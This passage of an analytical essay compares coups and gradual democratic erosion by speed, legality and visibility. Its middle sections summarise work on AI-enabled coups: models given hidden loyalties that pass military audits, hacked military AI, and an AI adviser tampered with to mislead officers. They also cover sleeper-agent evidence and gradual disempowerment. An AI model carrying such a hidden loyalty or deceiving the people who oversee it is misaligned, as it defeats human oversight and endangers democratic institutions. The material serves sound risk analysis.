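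All three conditions depend on the country's constitution, its army and how well the people involved keep secrets. If the conditions are common, the familiar combinations of speed, legality, visibility and reversibility only reflect which countries and periods scholars have studied. If the conditions are rare, those combinations will persist, even though nothing about taking power requires them.

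### Are there enough cases?

One objection to splitting the categories this finely is that it leaves too few cases to learn from. Haggard and Kaufman's sixteen cases of backsliding would average two per cell in a table of eight cells. Also recording whether soldiers took part and whether the target was the sitting leader would raise the number of cells to 32 and lower the average to half a case. Marsteintredet and Malamud trace the general problem to the political scientist Giovanni Sartori's observation that a concept covers fewer cases as it gains defining attributes.

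When a category combines several features, it hides which one causes an outcome. Suppose that foreign donors punish every fast, unlawful takeover and ignore every slow, lawful one. However many of these cases we collected, we couldn't tell whether donors were reacting to the speed or to the illegality. To find out, we would need fast, lawful takeovers or slow, unlawful ones. Marsteintredet and Malamud want fewer kinds of coup, but they also worry that analysts who put impeachments, revolutions and gradual erosion under one label will tend to assume that all three have the same causes and need the same remedies.

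If each feature adds a fixed amount to the chance of resistance, researchers need to estimate only four numbers, a baseline and three effects, instead of one for each of the eight cells. But one feature's effect may depend on another. According to the coordination argument, openness provokes resistance mainly when the act is illegal. To test that, researchers need the mixed cases, which are scarce.

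Google searches give a small example of what scoring the dimensions separately can reveal. Smith and Borba tracked monthly searches for *golpe de estado* in eighteen Latin American countries and for "coup" in the United States. Searches peaked in Peru in October 2019, around the time President Martín Vizcarra dismissed Congress, although he had arguably followed the constitution. Most milestones in the gradual takeover of Venezuela produced no such peak. This would be expected if suddenness alarms people even when the act is legal. But searches measure curiosity about a word, and politicians have their own reasons for using it. A series of small steps could also worry people just as much without producing a peak, because their searches would be spread over many months.

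## What AI is said to change

The arguments so far about speed and legality all depend on how people act. Officers watch one another before they choose a side, opponents need time to organise, and judges, legislators and voters need time to approve a change. AI could change this pattern if it took over some of these people's work or helped a leader get through the process faster. Writers on AI disagree about how likely that is and whether anyone would have to plan it.

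### AI-enabled coups

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that even dictators have always relied on soldiers, civil servants and workers, some of whom may refuse an order or warn its victims. The paper argues that if AI systems did those jobs, a handful of people or even one person could seize power in an established democracy.

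Forethought uses "coup" more broadly than most political scientists do. By the usual definition, a person must hold a position in the state to stage a coup, but in some of Forethought's examples the usurper is the head of an AI company, who holds no such position.

The report, published in April 2025, concerns AI systems far more capable than any that existed then. They would surpass top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, and could control robots that fully replace soldiers. Forethought acknowledges broad disagreement about whether and when anyone will build such systems, but says many researchers and industry leaders thought they could plausibly arrive in five or ten years. If each copy needed only as much computation as a human brain, companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030.

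Forethought identifies three ways in which such systems would make coups more likely. One is singular loyalty, in which an AI system is openly built to obey one person or a very small group. This could happen without a conspiracy. In one example, a country under threat from a rival hurries to replace soldiers with robots. Developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but never decide which takes priority, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders. In another example, a popular president announces that AI systems will replace staff across the executive branch and will put his directives first. He does this openly and may not be breaking any law. Officials resign and the press protests, but the courts let him go ahead.

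Another is secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve someone other than the system's stated principals. Forethought thinks company executives are the most likely to create it. A chief executive who has replaced the engineers with obedient AI systems could order them to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation would build it into the next until the army bought a descendant. By the time military inspectors tested that model, the tampering might be several generations old, and the model could try hard to pass.

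Forethought accepts that in 2025 it would have been very hard to insert a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system without anyone noticing. As evidence that the idea is feasible, it cites experiments with "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. These experiments show that a model can have a hidden disposition, but not that a well-equipped auditor would miss it. The law may not help much at this stage either, because Forethought lists inserting a secret loyalty as something that may not be technically illegal and would need a separate ban.

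The remaining risk is exclusive access, in which a few people control far stronger AI than anyone else has. Rising costs could force most developers to stop competing, or a government could merge them into one project. Within a company, executives could restrict their employees' access on security grounds while keeping their own. Companies were already using models internally for months before releasing them. If AI began to speed up AI research, a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap in capability.

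These risks reinforce one another. For example, an executive with AI researchers loyal to no one else can more easily build secret loyalties into AI systems, and one with exclusive access to the best models can hide those loyalties from auditors with weaker models.

### Routes to power

Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI. The army's machines might openly obey one person because of a badly designed command structure, or secretly obey someone outside the chain of command. An attacker might also hack the machines, which would be easier if one company's AI systems had designed most of them and reused the same software. Only these three routes require the army to have already deployed autonomous weapons. In the fourth, the usurper secretly builds a private force, using AI to design the weapons and robots to make them. Building a private army today takes many workers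 a long time, and some of them would reveal the plan.

An attacker wouldn't need to control the whole army. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out of the fight. But this may not hold if the attacker uses machines instead of soldiers. Some of the officers Singh describes backed the likely winner to spare their country bloodshed, and officers might be less reluctant to fire on a company's drones than on fellow soldiers.

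AI could also help a leader who has no robots. Governments often hold legal powers that they lack the staff to use in full. Suppose a tax office can audit only one business in a hundred. With cheap AI labour it could audit every business, and the leader could then pursue only the offences of political opponents. Each case might hold up in court, although choosing cases this way would be an abuse. A leader could also put loyal AI systems into bodies meant to check the executive, such as electoral commissions. Exclusive access to the best models would help the leader plan campaigns and find loopholes in the constitution.

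Forethought illustrates these routes with short fictional scenarios. In the hacking scenario, a president who faces an uncooperative legislature takes over the army's AI systems, imposes martial law and declares himself sole leader. In the build-out scenario, a company automates its whole workforce and grows rich. When the government tries to break up the company, the chief executive has robots make tiny drones, uses them against key officials and declares himself acting head of state.

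The executive coup takes longer. A head of state centralises AI development, uses it to win landslide elections and prosecutes opponents selectively. He then stages a cyberattack, blames it on a foreign power, invokes emergency powers and eventually dissolves the legislature. In the military coup, a few officers hack the AI adviser that most of the armed forces use, so that it tells everyone the coup already has broad support.

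| | Hacking of military systems | Secret build-out of force | Executive coup | Military coup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Fast | Fast | Slow, with a sudden end | Fast |
| Legality | Unlawful | Unlawful | Mostly lawful at first, then unlawful | Unlawful |
| Act | Partly hidden | Partly hidden | Partly hidden | Partly hidden |
| Actor | Open | Open | Partly hidden | Open |
| Aim | Hidden until the seizure | Hidden until the seizure | Partly hidden | Partly hidden |
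| Best guide to reversal | No close precedent | No close precedent | Past self-coups and aggrandizement | Past military coups |

The scenarios contain no dates, so the entries for speed are inferred from the order of events. The three fast takeovers are all unlawful, and the one that begins lawfully is the slowest. In these scenarios, AI lets fewer people carry out a takeover but doesn't change the familiar link between speed and illegality. The four scenarios are invented, so they can't show how often that link would hold in practice, but they do show that Forethought's warning doesn't depend on a takeover being both fast and lawful.

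Much of the "secret" build-out is also visible. The company raises trillions of dollars and builds factories and general-purpose robots, and the government is already worried about its power. The company hides only the conversion to weapons, so Forethought wants officials to oversee factories based on what they could produce, regardless of what their owners intend to make.

The military coup scenario closely fits Singh's coordination game. An AI adviser that both regimental commanders trusted could raise each one's estimate that the other would join. It could also coordinate them as a broadcast would, because if both know that most of the army uses the same adviser, each can assume that the other has received the same advice. This would fail if officers suspected that the adviser had been tampered with. Most of the army is still human in this scenario, so soldiers could also turn on the plotters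 once they discovered the deception.

Forethought is also concerned that after a successful takeover, a new ruler might stay in power indefinitely. The ruler could replace even close allies with loyal AI systems, so that nobody inside the regime could desert or stage a second coup. Strikes and civil disobedience might fail too, because AI could do the strikers' work. The scenarios end too early to illustrate this. The argument also assumes that machines could keep the whole state running, which is a much stronger condition than having enough of them to seize the capital.

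### Losing control without a usurper

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without anyone seizing it. In its account, economies and states serve human interests as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but perhaps more because these institutions can't function without people. A state that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has a reason to educate them and keep their goodwill.

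In the United States, payment for labour has made up around 60 percent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent. If AI did most of the work, less money would reach workers, and businesses would have less reason to make what people want. The state would also depend less on its citizens. A complete tax boycott would ruin a government that gets 80 percent of its revenue from ordinary citizens. If taxes on AI companies came to provide 90 percent, the same boycott would cost the government only a tenth of its income.

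Competition drives the process. A company that insists on human oversight may lose business to one that lets AI decide, and a country that keeps humans in charge of its defence may fall behind a rival that doesn't. Handing decisions to AI can therefore make sense for each of them. Some obvious remedies could make matters worse. For example, if the state supported unemployed citizens out of AI revenue, they would rely on a state that no longer depended on them.

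Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, would be slow and mostly lawful, though they expect some companies to hand authority to AI regardless of the letter of the law. Most steps would be public, but prosperity and efficient services could hide their combined effect. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI systems to tell them what the existing law was, which laws to pass and how to write them.

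Kulveit and colleagues call the eventual loss of influence "effectively irreversible". Citizens would have little left to withhold from the state, and AI-run security forces might predict and stop an uprising before it began. Kulveit and colleagues and Forethought both compare this with states that live off oil revenue, which tend to be less accountable to their citizens. The comparison supports the idea that states become less accountable when they depend less on their citizens, but not the claim that the change is irreversible. Norway was already a democracy when it struck oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can survive a government's new source of income. But a fully automated state, unlike an oil state, would not need human soldiers and officials.

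Gradual disempowerment isn't a power grab by the definition used for the historical cases, because no person or small group attempts it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many agents involved and no single defining event. But gradual disempowerment could make a later power grab, such as a fast coup, much easier, even if nobody plans for it to do so. A government that has automated its ministries and its police has removed many of the people who might have refused a usurper's orders.

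Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that societies resist when they are heading towards catastrophe. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out the opposition that would slow or reverse it. People act on what they expect. For example, depositors who think a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Fear of losing control to AI could likewise set off mass mobilisation or open conflict long before the loss occurred. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity".

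Bermeo points out that slow takeovers lack a spark to set off protest. If Jedlička is right, the expectation of disempowerment could provide one. He is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss resistance and argue that companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion against it. But they don't show that the companies would overcome this resistance, so their argument establishes that disempowerment is a danger but not that it is likely.

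### The sceptical view

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that AI will transform institutions so quickly. They set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, and restated it later that year in a newsletter of the same name. They regard AI as significant and compare it to electricity, but they argue that a long chain of events separates a new capability from its effects on society. Developers have to turn a model into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to change their structures, rules and sometimes the law. People can shape or block what happens at each stage.

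They give several examples of slow adoption. In American Medical Association surveys, 11 percent of doctors in 2023 and about 12 percent in 2024 said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. Liability, professional codes and regulation discourage doctors from handing decisions over to AI. Air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are plain. Almost a year after OpenAI added slower "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users chose one on a given day.

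That last figure can also support the opposite conclusion. When OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose between models automatically, use of the thinking models rose dramatically. One company's decision removed a barrier that had depended on the habits of millions of users. A head of state might do something similar by ordering ministries to adopt AI, especially in a war or another emergency, when Forethought expects scrutiny to be weakest. The medical figures have a different limitation, which is that they describe doctors who face lawsuits if they are careless. A leader who means to seize power may fear the consequences of carelessness much less than failing.

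The argument from slow adoption is strongest against those of Forethought's routes that need an automated army or civil service. Procurement, budgeting and testing would take years, and legislators and soldiers would see the change coming. The argument is weaker against exclusive access and secret loyalties, because these begin inside the company that develops the AI, and an executive can use a model there before society adopts it.

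Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can keep AI systems under control without first giving them the right goals, and that this doesn't look especially hard. Their argument is much less reassuring about a person giving the orders than about an AI system that disobeys, since a usurper would want a perfectly controllable system. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, also sceptical, call it a category error to treat large models as self-motivated agents in the making in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026). Even if they are right, Forethought's scenarios require only that machines obey, and Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires only that institutions find machines cheaper than people.

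The sceptics accept that AI could damage democracy. According to Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor count concentration of power, the erosion of democratic institutions and support for authoritarianism among AI's most pressing risks. Executive aggrandizement aided by AI would fit their view easily, but they would be more surprised if a company went from a research breakthrough to control of the capital within a year or two.

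They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems become able to improve themselves recursively, with each generation building a better one. They mainly reply that many limits on AI's power lie outside the technology, so a better design can't remove them. But they write that these limits "are (and should be)" external, and they describe their view as a prescription as well as a prediction. The claim that law, publicity and human consent will keep binding people who use AI is therefore partly a recommendation. Institutions have to choose to keep those limits, and a usurper would try to stop them from doing so.

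The sceptics and Forethought disagree less about policy than about forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in very few hands. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later reply to a critic, they call this approach brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, and they prefer defences spread across society. Forethought would restrict some military and hacking capabilities, but it warns against merging AI development into one project and wants several companies to supply the army. It also wants legislators, auditors and employees to be able to use advanced models, so that no one group has exclusive access.

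### Claims that evidence can test

No state is yet run by the systems Forethought describes, but researchers can use evidence about past takeovers and present institutions to partly test the claims each view depends on.

One claim is that AI will let people seize power with fewer accomplices. Researchers can assess this by listing the people whose knowing help past takeovers required and asking which of their jobs a machine could do. The claim is more plausible if today's armies let one person direct thousands of autonomous weapons than if several officials have to approve every major order, as Forethought recommends, because a usurper would then still need accomplices. A plot with fewer accomplices would also be less likely to leak, though how much less depends on who else could detect it.

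Another claim is that AI will let leaders act lawfully at greater speed. AI can shorten the time it takes to draft a decree or search a constitution for loopholes, but not a waiting period the constitution imposes or the wait for an election. Correa, for instance, could not abolish term limits in Ecuador until his party had won enough seats in the 2013 election. The effect of AI therefore depends on how much of the delay in past lawful takeovers came from paperwork rather than from fixed procedures and the need for votes.

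Forethought and Kulveit and colleagues also claim that AI will leave fewer ways to reverse a takeover. Testing this requires knowing how opponents reversed earlier ones. If they usually relied on strikes or on soldiers who refused to fire, automation threatens the methods that worked. The danger is less direct if they usually relied on elections and courts. In South Korea, mass protests pushed parliament into impeaching President Park Geun-hye in December 2016, and the Constitutional Court removed her the following March. That method would still work in a highly automated state as long as members of parliament needed votes and the executive obeyed the court.

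## Do the dimensions move together in the data?

Researchers can test these claims using several large lists of past coups, self-coups and democratic declines, but none can yet show how often speed and illegality go together. Some lists include a case only if it was sudden or illegal, while the broader ones measure time in years or include declines that nobody planned.

### What each list includes

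Powell and Thyne's dataset contains 457 coup attempts, all open, illegal and aimed at removing the sitting executive. They set no time limit, but most coups are over within days. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a thesis on coups and self-coups, points out that their definition also excludes attempts to change a policy or to take only part of a leader's power. A general who made the president a figurehead without removing him would not appear in the data.

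The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, has a wider scope. It lists 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026, made up of 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. It also includes self-coups, and classifies the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 as both a self-coup and a coup by dissidents. What the list includes affects even simple statistics such as the success rate, which is 54 percent without the conspiracies and 41 percent with them.

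Researchers who compile coup lists also draw on one another's work. According to the Cline Center's version history, its two most recent expansions added 161 events to a list of about 1,000. Of these, 48 came from the annual search for new cases and 113 from re-examining other researchers' work, including 66 events that Powell and Thyne had discarded. The Center for Systemic Peace's *Coup Data Codebook 2015* (2015) describes a similar check in 2011, when researchers compared another coup list with Powell and Thyne's and added some cases. Agreement between two coup lists is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if each team had worked alone.

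The main source on self-coups is Goldsmith's *Power Grabs from the Top* (2024), which combines eight international datasets with his own research and verifies 147 cases between 1950 and 2022. The existing sources differed a good deal on which events counted. Goldsmith counts only sudden, illegal acts in which the sitting leader takes a direct part. In an illustrative analysis, he found that economic aid tended to make competitive elections less likely after self-coups, unlike after ordinary coups. Both kinds of coup are fast and illegal, so speed and illegality can't easily explain that difference, and who seized power may matter more.

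*Incumbent takeovers* (Baturo and Tolstrup 2023) starts from the leader instead, and counts 495 takeovers by 279 leaders in 132 countries between 1918 and 2019. A case qualifies if a sitting leader expanded their own power, whether by closing parliament or by avoiding a term limit, so the list can include fast and slow cases, and lawful and unlawful ones. It covers both democracies and autocracies, including Viktor Orbán's Hungary and Xi Jinping's China, partly because a long takeover often turns one type of regime into the other.

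This broader scope matters because coup lists leave out many regime changes. *How Economic Crises Make Incumbent Leaders Change Their Regimes from Within*, published by IGCC, a University of California research institute, draws on two centuries of global data and stresses how often incumbents change a regime themselves, without a coup or revolution.

V-Dem uses the Episodes of Regime Transformation data to identify autocratization. A country enters an episode when its Electoral Democracy Index falls by at least 0.1 in total, regardless of how anyone took power. V-Dem counted 44 countries in such episodes at the end of 2025. They include Croatia and the United Kingdom, and being on the list doesn't show that anyone in a country attempted a power grab. Another 24 countries had fallen by between 0.05 and 0.1, too little to qualify. The threshold also excludes many coups in dictatorships, because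 a country that scores 0.08 can't lose 0.1.

| List | Period | Size | What qualifies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne | 1950–2010 | 457 attempts | Open, illegal attempt to remove the executive | Lawful, secret and leader-led takeovers |
| Cline Center | 1945–2026 | 1,161 events | Coup, attempted coup or conspiracy | Gradual, lawful takeovers |
| Goldsmith | 1950–2022 | 147 self-coups | Sudden, illegal act by a sitting leader | Slow or lawful takeovers |
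| Baturo and Tolstrup | 1918–2019 | 495 takeovers | Expansion of power by a sitting leader | Takeovers by anyone else |
| Episodes data | From 1900 | 44 countries declining in 2025 | Fall of 0.1 on the electoral index | Takeovers that barely move the index |

### How pooling can create a correlation

A list of coups contains no lawful cases to compare. Adding a list of gradual takeovers, most of them lawful, supplies such cases but may also create a correlation that comes entirely from the rules for including cases.

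Imagine a world with 400 power grabs, 100 in each combination of fast or slow and lawful or unlawful. Speed and legality are unrelated here, since half of the fast cases and half of the slow ones are unlawful. Now suppose researchers find all the cases that fit the definition of a coup or of executive aggrandizement, but only a fifth of the mixed cases.

| | Unlawful | Lawful |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | 100 found of 100 | 20 found of 100 |
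| **Slow** | 20 found of 100 | 100 found of 100 |

The usual measure of correlation for a table like this is phi, which is 0 when two traits are unrelated and 1 when they always go together. If $a$ and $b$ are the numbers in the top row and $c$ and $d$ the numbers in the bottom row, then

$$\phi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}} = \frac{100 \times 100 - 20 \times 20}{120 \times 120} \approx 0.67$$

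The true correlation between speed and illegality is zero, but the two look closely linked in the 240 pooled cases, where 83 percent of fast power grabs are unlawful, compared with 17 percent of slow ones. Collecting ten times as many cases in the same way would produce the same false link with more apparent precision.

The size of the error depends on the share of mixed cases that researchers find. If that share is $r$, and the four groups are really equal in size, phi works out as

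$$\phi = \frac{1-r}{1+r}$$

If researchers find half of the mixed cases, they measure a correlation of 0.33, and if they find four-fifths, they measure 0.11. Missing mixed cases also exaggerates a real link. If there were 90 fast unlawful cases, 90 slow lawful ones and 10 of each mixed kind, the true phi would be 0.8, but researchers who found only a fifth of the mixed cases would measure 0.96.

Nobody knows the real value of $r$. Powell and Thyne rejected only 45 events for being legal attempts to remove a leader, but this doesn't establish that fast lawful takeovers are rare. The events they examined came from earlier datasets whose compilers were looking for coups, so a lawful takeover that nobody had called a coup would not have been included.

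### The length of a takeover

A single list that included every combination would make pooling datasets unnecessary. Baturo and Tolstrup's list comes closest for sitting leaders, but they drew on eleven earlier datasets as well as their own coding, so some of those datasets' rules for including cases may still affect which cases they found.

They estimate the year in which each takeover began, the time to takeover and the length of takeover spells. They need spells because leaders often expand their power more than once. The 279 leaders in the data account for 495 takeovers, or about 1.8 each. Suppose a president closes parliament in a single day in her third year and abolishes term limits by decree five years later. A researcher who times each event separately records two fast takeovers, but one who times the whole spell, from the first event to the last, records one slow takeover lasting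 five years. Both records are accurate, so the measured link between speed and illegality could depend on whether researchers time events or spells.

Durations alone also can't show whether the quick takeovers were usually unlawful. To find out, researchers would have to score each takeover's legality separately and compare it with the timing. They would also need more precise dates, because a start year can't distinguish a takeover that took a weekend from one that took ten months.

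One ruler can appear in the data as both a fast and a slow seizure of power, as Pinochet does in Chile. *Personalism and Executive Takeovers*, a conference paper by Baturo and Tolstrup, classifies the military regime that began with the 1973 coup as personalist only from 1978, as Pinochet came to dominate it. The armed forces took the state from Allende in a day, but Pinochet needed about five years to gain personal control over the regime. A coup list records the first, while a list of incumbent takeovers would record the second. If researchers pool the lists without linking the two entries, they will treat successive stages of one dictatorship as independent cases.

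### Why visibility is the hardest to measure

Fast lawful takeovers are hard to find partly because researchers haven't looked for them under that description. Hidden takeovers are even harder to find. Researchers who look for them may find nothing, because a secret plot usually enters a dataset only after somebody exposes it. Exposure is more likely if the plot fails, because the plotters may then face a public trial instead of controlling the police, the archives and much of the press.

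Suppose there are 100 secret takeover attempts and half succeed. Investigators later expose 60 percent of the failures but only 10 percent of the successes. The dataset will contain 30 failures and 5 successes, so secret takeovers will seem to succeed 14 percent of the time instead of 50 percent, because most of the successes are missing from the data.

The Cline Center's 281 conspiracies are useful because some other coup lists, including Powell and Thyne's, leave out plots that never became attempts. But the Cline Center can include only reported plots, and it requires at least two sources for each. This is a sensible protection against rumour, since governments sometimes invent plots to justify arresting opponents, but it also excludes real plots that left little evidence. Known plots can also be hard to classify. The Cline Center has reclassified a Brazilian event of December 2022 from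 an attempted coup to a conspiracy, and in February 2026 it withdrew a new version of the data within about a week because it had wrongly labelled one event a conspiracy.

It is often as hard to establish who was behind a coup as whether it happened. The Cline Center records whether a foreign government took part, but not which one. Its staff have had to deny press reports that they had documented more than 300 cases of American involvement, because they never carried out such a study.

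Differences in the available records also distort comparisons over time. Historians have had decades to search the archives for foreign involvement in the coups of the 1950s, but many records on recent takeovers are still closed. If researchers score only what they now know, older takeovers will tend to look more secretive than recent ones even if the actual level of secrecy hasn't changed.

Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many cases are missing by comparing two independent searches. Suppose one team finds 60 takeovers, another finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The first team found 30 of the second team's 50, or 60 percent. If it also found 60 percent of all takeovers, there were about 100 in total. The two lists together contain 80 different takeovers, so about 20 are missing from both.

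This method works badly for the existing coup lists because their compilers have copied from one another. If copying raised the overlap from 30 to 45, the estimated total would fall to 67 and the lists would look almost complete. The method works worst for hidden successes, because both teams rely on public records and will tend to miss the same cases.

### The United States in 2025

The United States under President Donald Trump is a possible recent example of a fast takeover that wasn't a coup. In its 2026 report, V-Dem describes the country's decline as the most rapid executive aggrandizement in modern history. The US score on the Liberal Democracy Index fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in 2025, a loss of 24 percent, and its rank fell from 20th to 51st of 179 countries. V-Dem estimates that a similar decline took more than four years under Orbán in Hungary, eight under Aleksandar Vučić in Serbia,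 and about a decade under both Narendra Modi in India and Erdoğan in Turkey.

The measure of how well the legislature constrains the executive fell the most, from 0.86 to 0.61. V-Dem's experts now consider Congress unlikely to question or investigate unlawful conduct by the executive. Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws, most of them on minor matters. He also dismissed inspectors general, who audit government departments from within, at 17 or more agencies.

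The comparison supports a narrower claim than "unprecedented". The American decline is clearly exceptional only among gradual declines, and more clearly so on the liberal index than on the electoral one. The chart behind the comparison covers only the United States and five other countries, and Venezuela isn't among them. In the older V-Dem data that Lührmann and Lindberg used, Venezuela's electoral index fell by 0.12 in its worst year, slightly more than the American fall of 0.10 in 2025. Chile's fell far more than either after its coup, though the two versions of the data aren't strictly comparable.

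A democracy score can also fall fast without a fast takeover. The steps V-Dem describes in the American case were spread over 2025, so its speed is at most intermediate on the scale used here. It is also doubtful that the executive has gained de facto control over the other branches. V-Dem reports that federal courts have blocked many parts of an order on elections and that four judges ruled against orders targeting law firms. The scores for election quality still reflect the 2024 vote, which V-Dem considers free and fair.

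The steps also differ in legality. V-Dem objects that the administration cancelled spending Congress had approved, despite a 1974 law against doing so, but notes that the Supreme Court has widened the president's control over spending. When the court restricted Trump's tariffs, he imposed a new one under a different legal provision. Under the legality rule set out earlier, some of these steps count as lawful, some as unlawful and many as contested. The case therefore doesn't fit neatly into any of the four combinations of speed and legality.

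V-Dem asks its experts directly about legality, in a question on whether the executive respects the constitution. Its list of American indicators that fell substantially includes compliance with court rulings but not respect for the constitution. This doesn't prove that every step was constitutional, since a decline may have been too small or uncertain to make the list. But researchers could use the indicator for a rough test of the link between speed and illegality across many countries. For each episode of autocratization, they could compare the largest one-year fall on the electoral index with the change in respect for the constitution, without first deciding which cases were coups.

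### The dispute over expert ratings

That test, like the American finding, would depend on expert judgement, which Little and Meng have challenged. They used objective indicators, such as how incumbents perform in elections, and found little global decline in democracy over the previous decade.

If experts have become more pessimistic, a decline could look faster as well as larger. For example, power in a country might shift steadily over five years, but experts might notice only in the fourth, when the foreign press becomes alarmed. If they then lowered many scores at once, a gradual takeover would look abrupt in the data. An abrupt takeover could also look gradual if experts were slow to accept that a respected democracy had changed.

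V-Dem's researchers found no such pessimism among their coders. They have also replied that easily counted facts cover only part of what democracy means. For example, an incumbent can jail journalists and still lose an election. Incumbents who win may simply be popular, so election results need interpretation as much as expert scores do.

The components of the index give some further evidence. In a commentary printed with the 2026 report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators, led by Michael Coppedge, show that the recent global decline in democracy began with freedom of expression and association. Where countries still hold regular elections, the average quality of those elections has hardly changed. If this is right, measures based on election results would show little decline even if democracy were eroding. Experts also rate election quality, so general pessimism among them should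 have lowered those scores too. This is a reasonable argument against a general bias, but it doesn't rule out pessimism about particular subjects such as the media.

The same check works less well for the United States because the experts hadn't yet reassessed the election questions, which would have provided the best comparison. But they didn't simply mark everything down. Between 2024 and 2025 the score for freedom of association fell only from 0.94 to 0.91, much less than the score for legislative constraints.

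The four investigators stand by V-Dem's data but criticise the report for exaggerated language and too little attention to uncertainty. The average country's liberal score fell only from 0.374 to 0.372 in 2025, and the change was not statistically significant in 175 of 179 countries. The investigators still accept that the United States had the largest annual decline in its history. That finding is better supported than claims of a worldwide collapse, although both rest on the same method.

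Objective facts can help with the American case too, but only partly. Anyone can count executive orders, dismissals and lawsuits, and V-Dem cites estimates that more than 300,000 employees left the federal government in 2025. But a smaller civil service doesn't by itself give a president more power than the rules allow. Someone still has to judge who left, who replaced them and whether the remaining officials can refuse an unlawful order.

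The commentary also suggests a way to distinguish coups from aggrandizement without defining either by speed or legality. Coups in countries such as Mali, Niger and Myanmar have lowered the score for elected officials, because soldiers replaced the people voters had chosen. Aggrandizement has mainly lowered the scores for expression and association. Researchers could group cases by which component fell first, then measure speed and legality separately. This method would still miss hidden takeovers, and a self-coup could resemble either group depending on whether the leader closed the legislature.

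### What a suitable dataset would record

To test whether the dimensions are correlated, researchers would first need a rule for selecting cases that doesn't depend on any of them. They could take a random sample of countries and years, and search each one for attempts to gain more control of the army, the budget, the courts or the appointment of officials than the rules were meant to allow. Most searches would find nothing, so this method would take a lot of work. But it would give a fast lawful takeover the same chance of entering the sample as a coup, provided that both left enough evidence.

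Researchers would then date each case's preparation, execution and consolidation, to the day where possible. They would score legality step by step, using the tests set out earlier. To measure visibility, they would record when the public could first have known about the act, the actor and the aim. If a case was exposed after ten years, they would use the date of exposure, so that later discoveries weren't treated as public knowledge from the start. They would also date any reversals and mark cases that were still unfinished.

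Different coders should score speed and legality. A coder who has just read that a president seized power overnight may be quicker to call the seizure illegal, and a coder who thinks badly of a government may give it worse scores on every dimension. Either habit would create a correlation between the scores even in a representative sample. Researchers can reduce the problem by giving one team only the dates and another only the legal documents, with the country's name removed where practical, and by reporting how often coders within each team disagree.

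The Democratic Erosion Consortium's *Democratic Erosion Event Dataset and Autocratic Consolidation Event Dataset* (2025), a codebook for collecting individual events, provides some of the groundwork. Events are a better starting point than annual scores for this purpose because researchers can group them into takeovers in more than one way and check whether the results change.

A random sample might still contain too few mixed cases to be useful, so researchers would probably have to look harder for those. This would also be selection, but they could correct for it if they recorded how they searched. For example, if they investigated every suspected fast lawful takeover but only one in five suspected coups, chosen at random, they could count each of those coups five times to recover the right proportions. The existing lists can't be corrected this way because nobody knows what share of each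 kind of takeover their compilers missed.

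## Can a fast seizure of power be lawful? Emergency powers

Emergency powers are the most likely route to a seizure of power that is both fast and lawful. They let a leader take steps in one evening that would otherwise require months of legislation, such as detaining opponents without trial or censoring the press.

### How emergency powers work

About nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024), which compares 351 past and present constitutions. At least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014.

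In 2017, 81 percent of emergency provisions gave the head of state the power to declare an emergency, up from 59 percent in 1950. Roughly half list war as a ground for declaring one, and nearly four in ten list internal security or natural disaster. A quarter list "general danger", which could cover almost anything.

Just over half require someone else to approve the declaration, usually the legislature. The deadline matters too, because a vote two months later can't prevent arrests on the first night. About 69 percent of constitutions let the government suspend some rights during an emergency, and only 15 percent of emergency provisions expressly forbid dissolving the legislature.

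Finally, the provisions may limit how long the powers last. Only 36 percent of constitutions set a time limit and require the legislature's consent to extend it. The Roman Republic was stricter. The two consuls who normally governed appointed a dictator for at most six months, and they could not choose an active consul (Voigt 2021, *Contracting for Catastrophe*). This kept the extra powers out of the consuls' hands, whereas a modern president often declares the emergency and then uses the powers it brings.

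Bjørnskov and Voigt combine these features into an index from 0 to 1. Half of it measures how easily a government can declare an emergency, and half measures how much power the government gains. The average rose from 0.23 in 1950 to almost 0.35 in 2011. Democracies and autocracies both average 0.31, so an autocracy's written emergency provisions don't look unusual.

A high score on one half of the index can offset a low score on the other. A constitution that lets a president declare an emergency alone but grants no extra powers would score 0.5, as would one that requires a vote in the legislature but then grants everything. The second is much more useful to a leader with a loyal majority. The index also leaves out emergency powers that come from ordinary statutes.

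### Who decides on the exception

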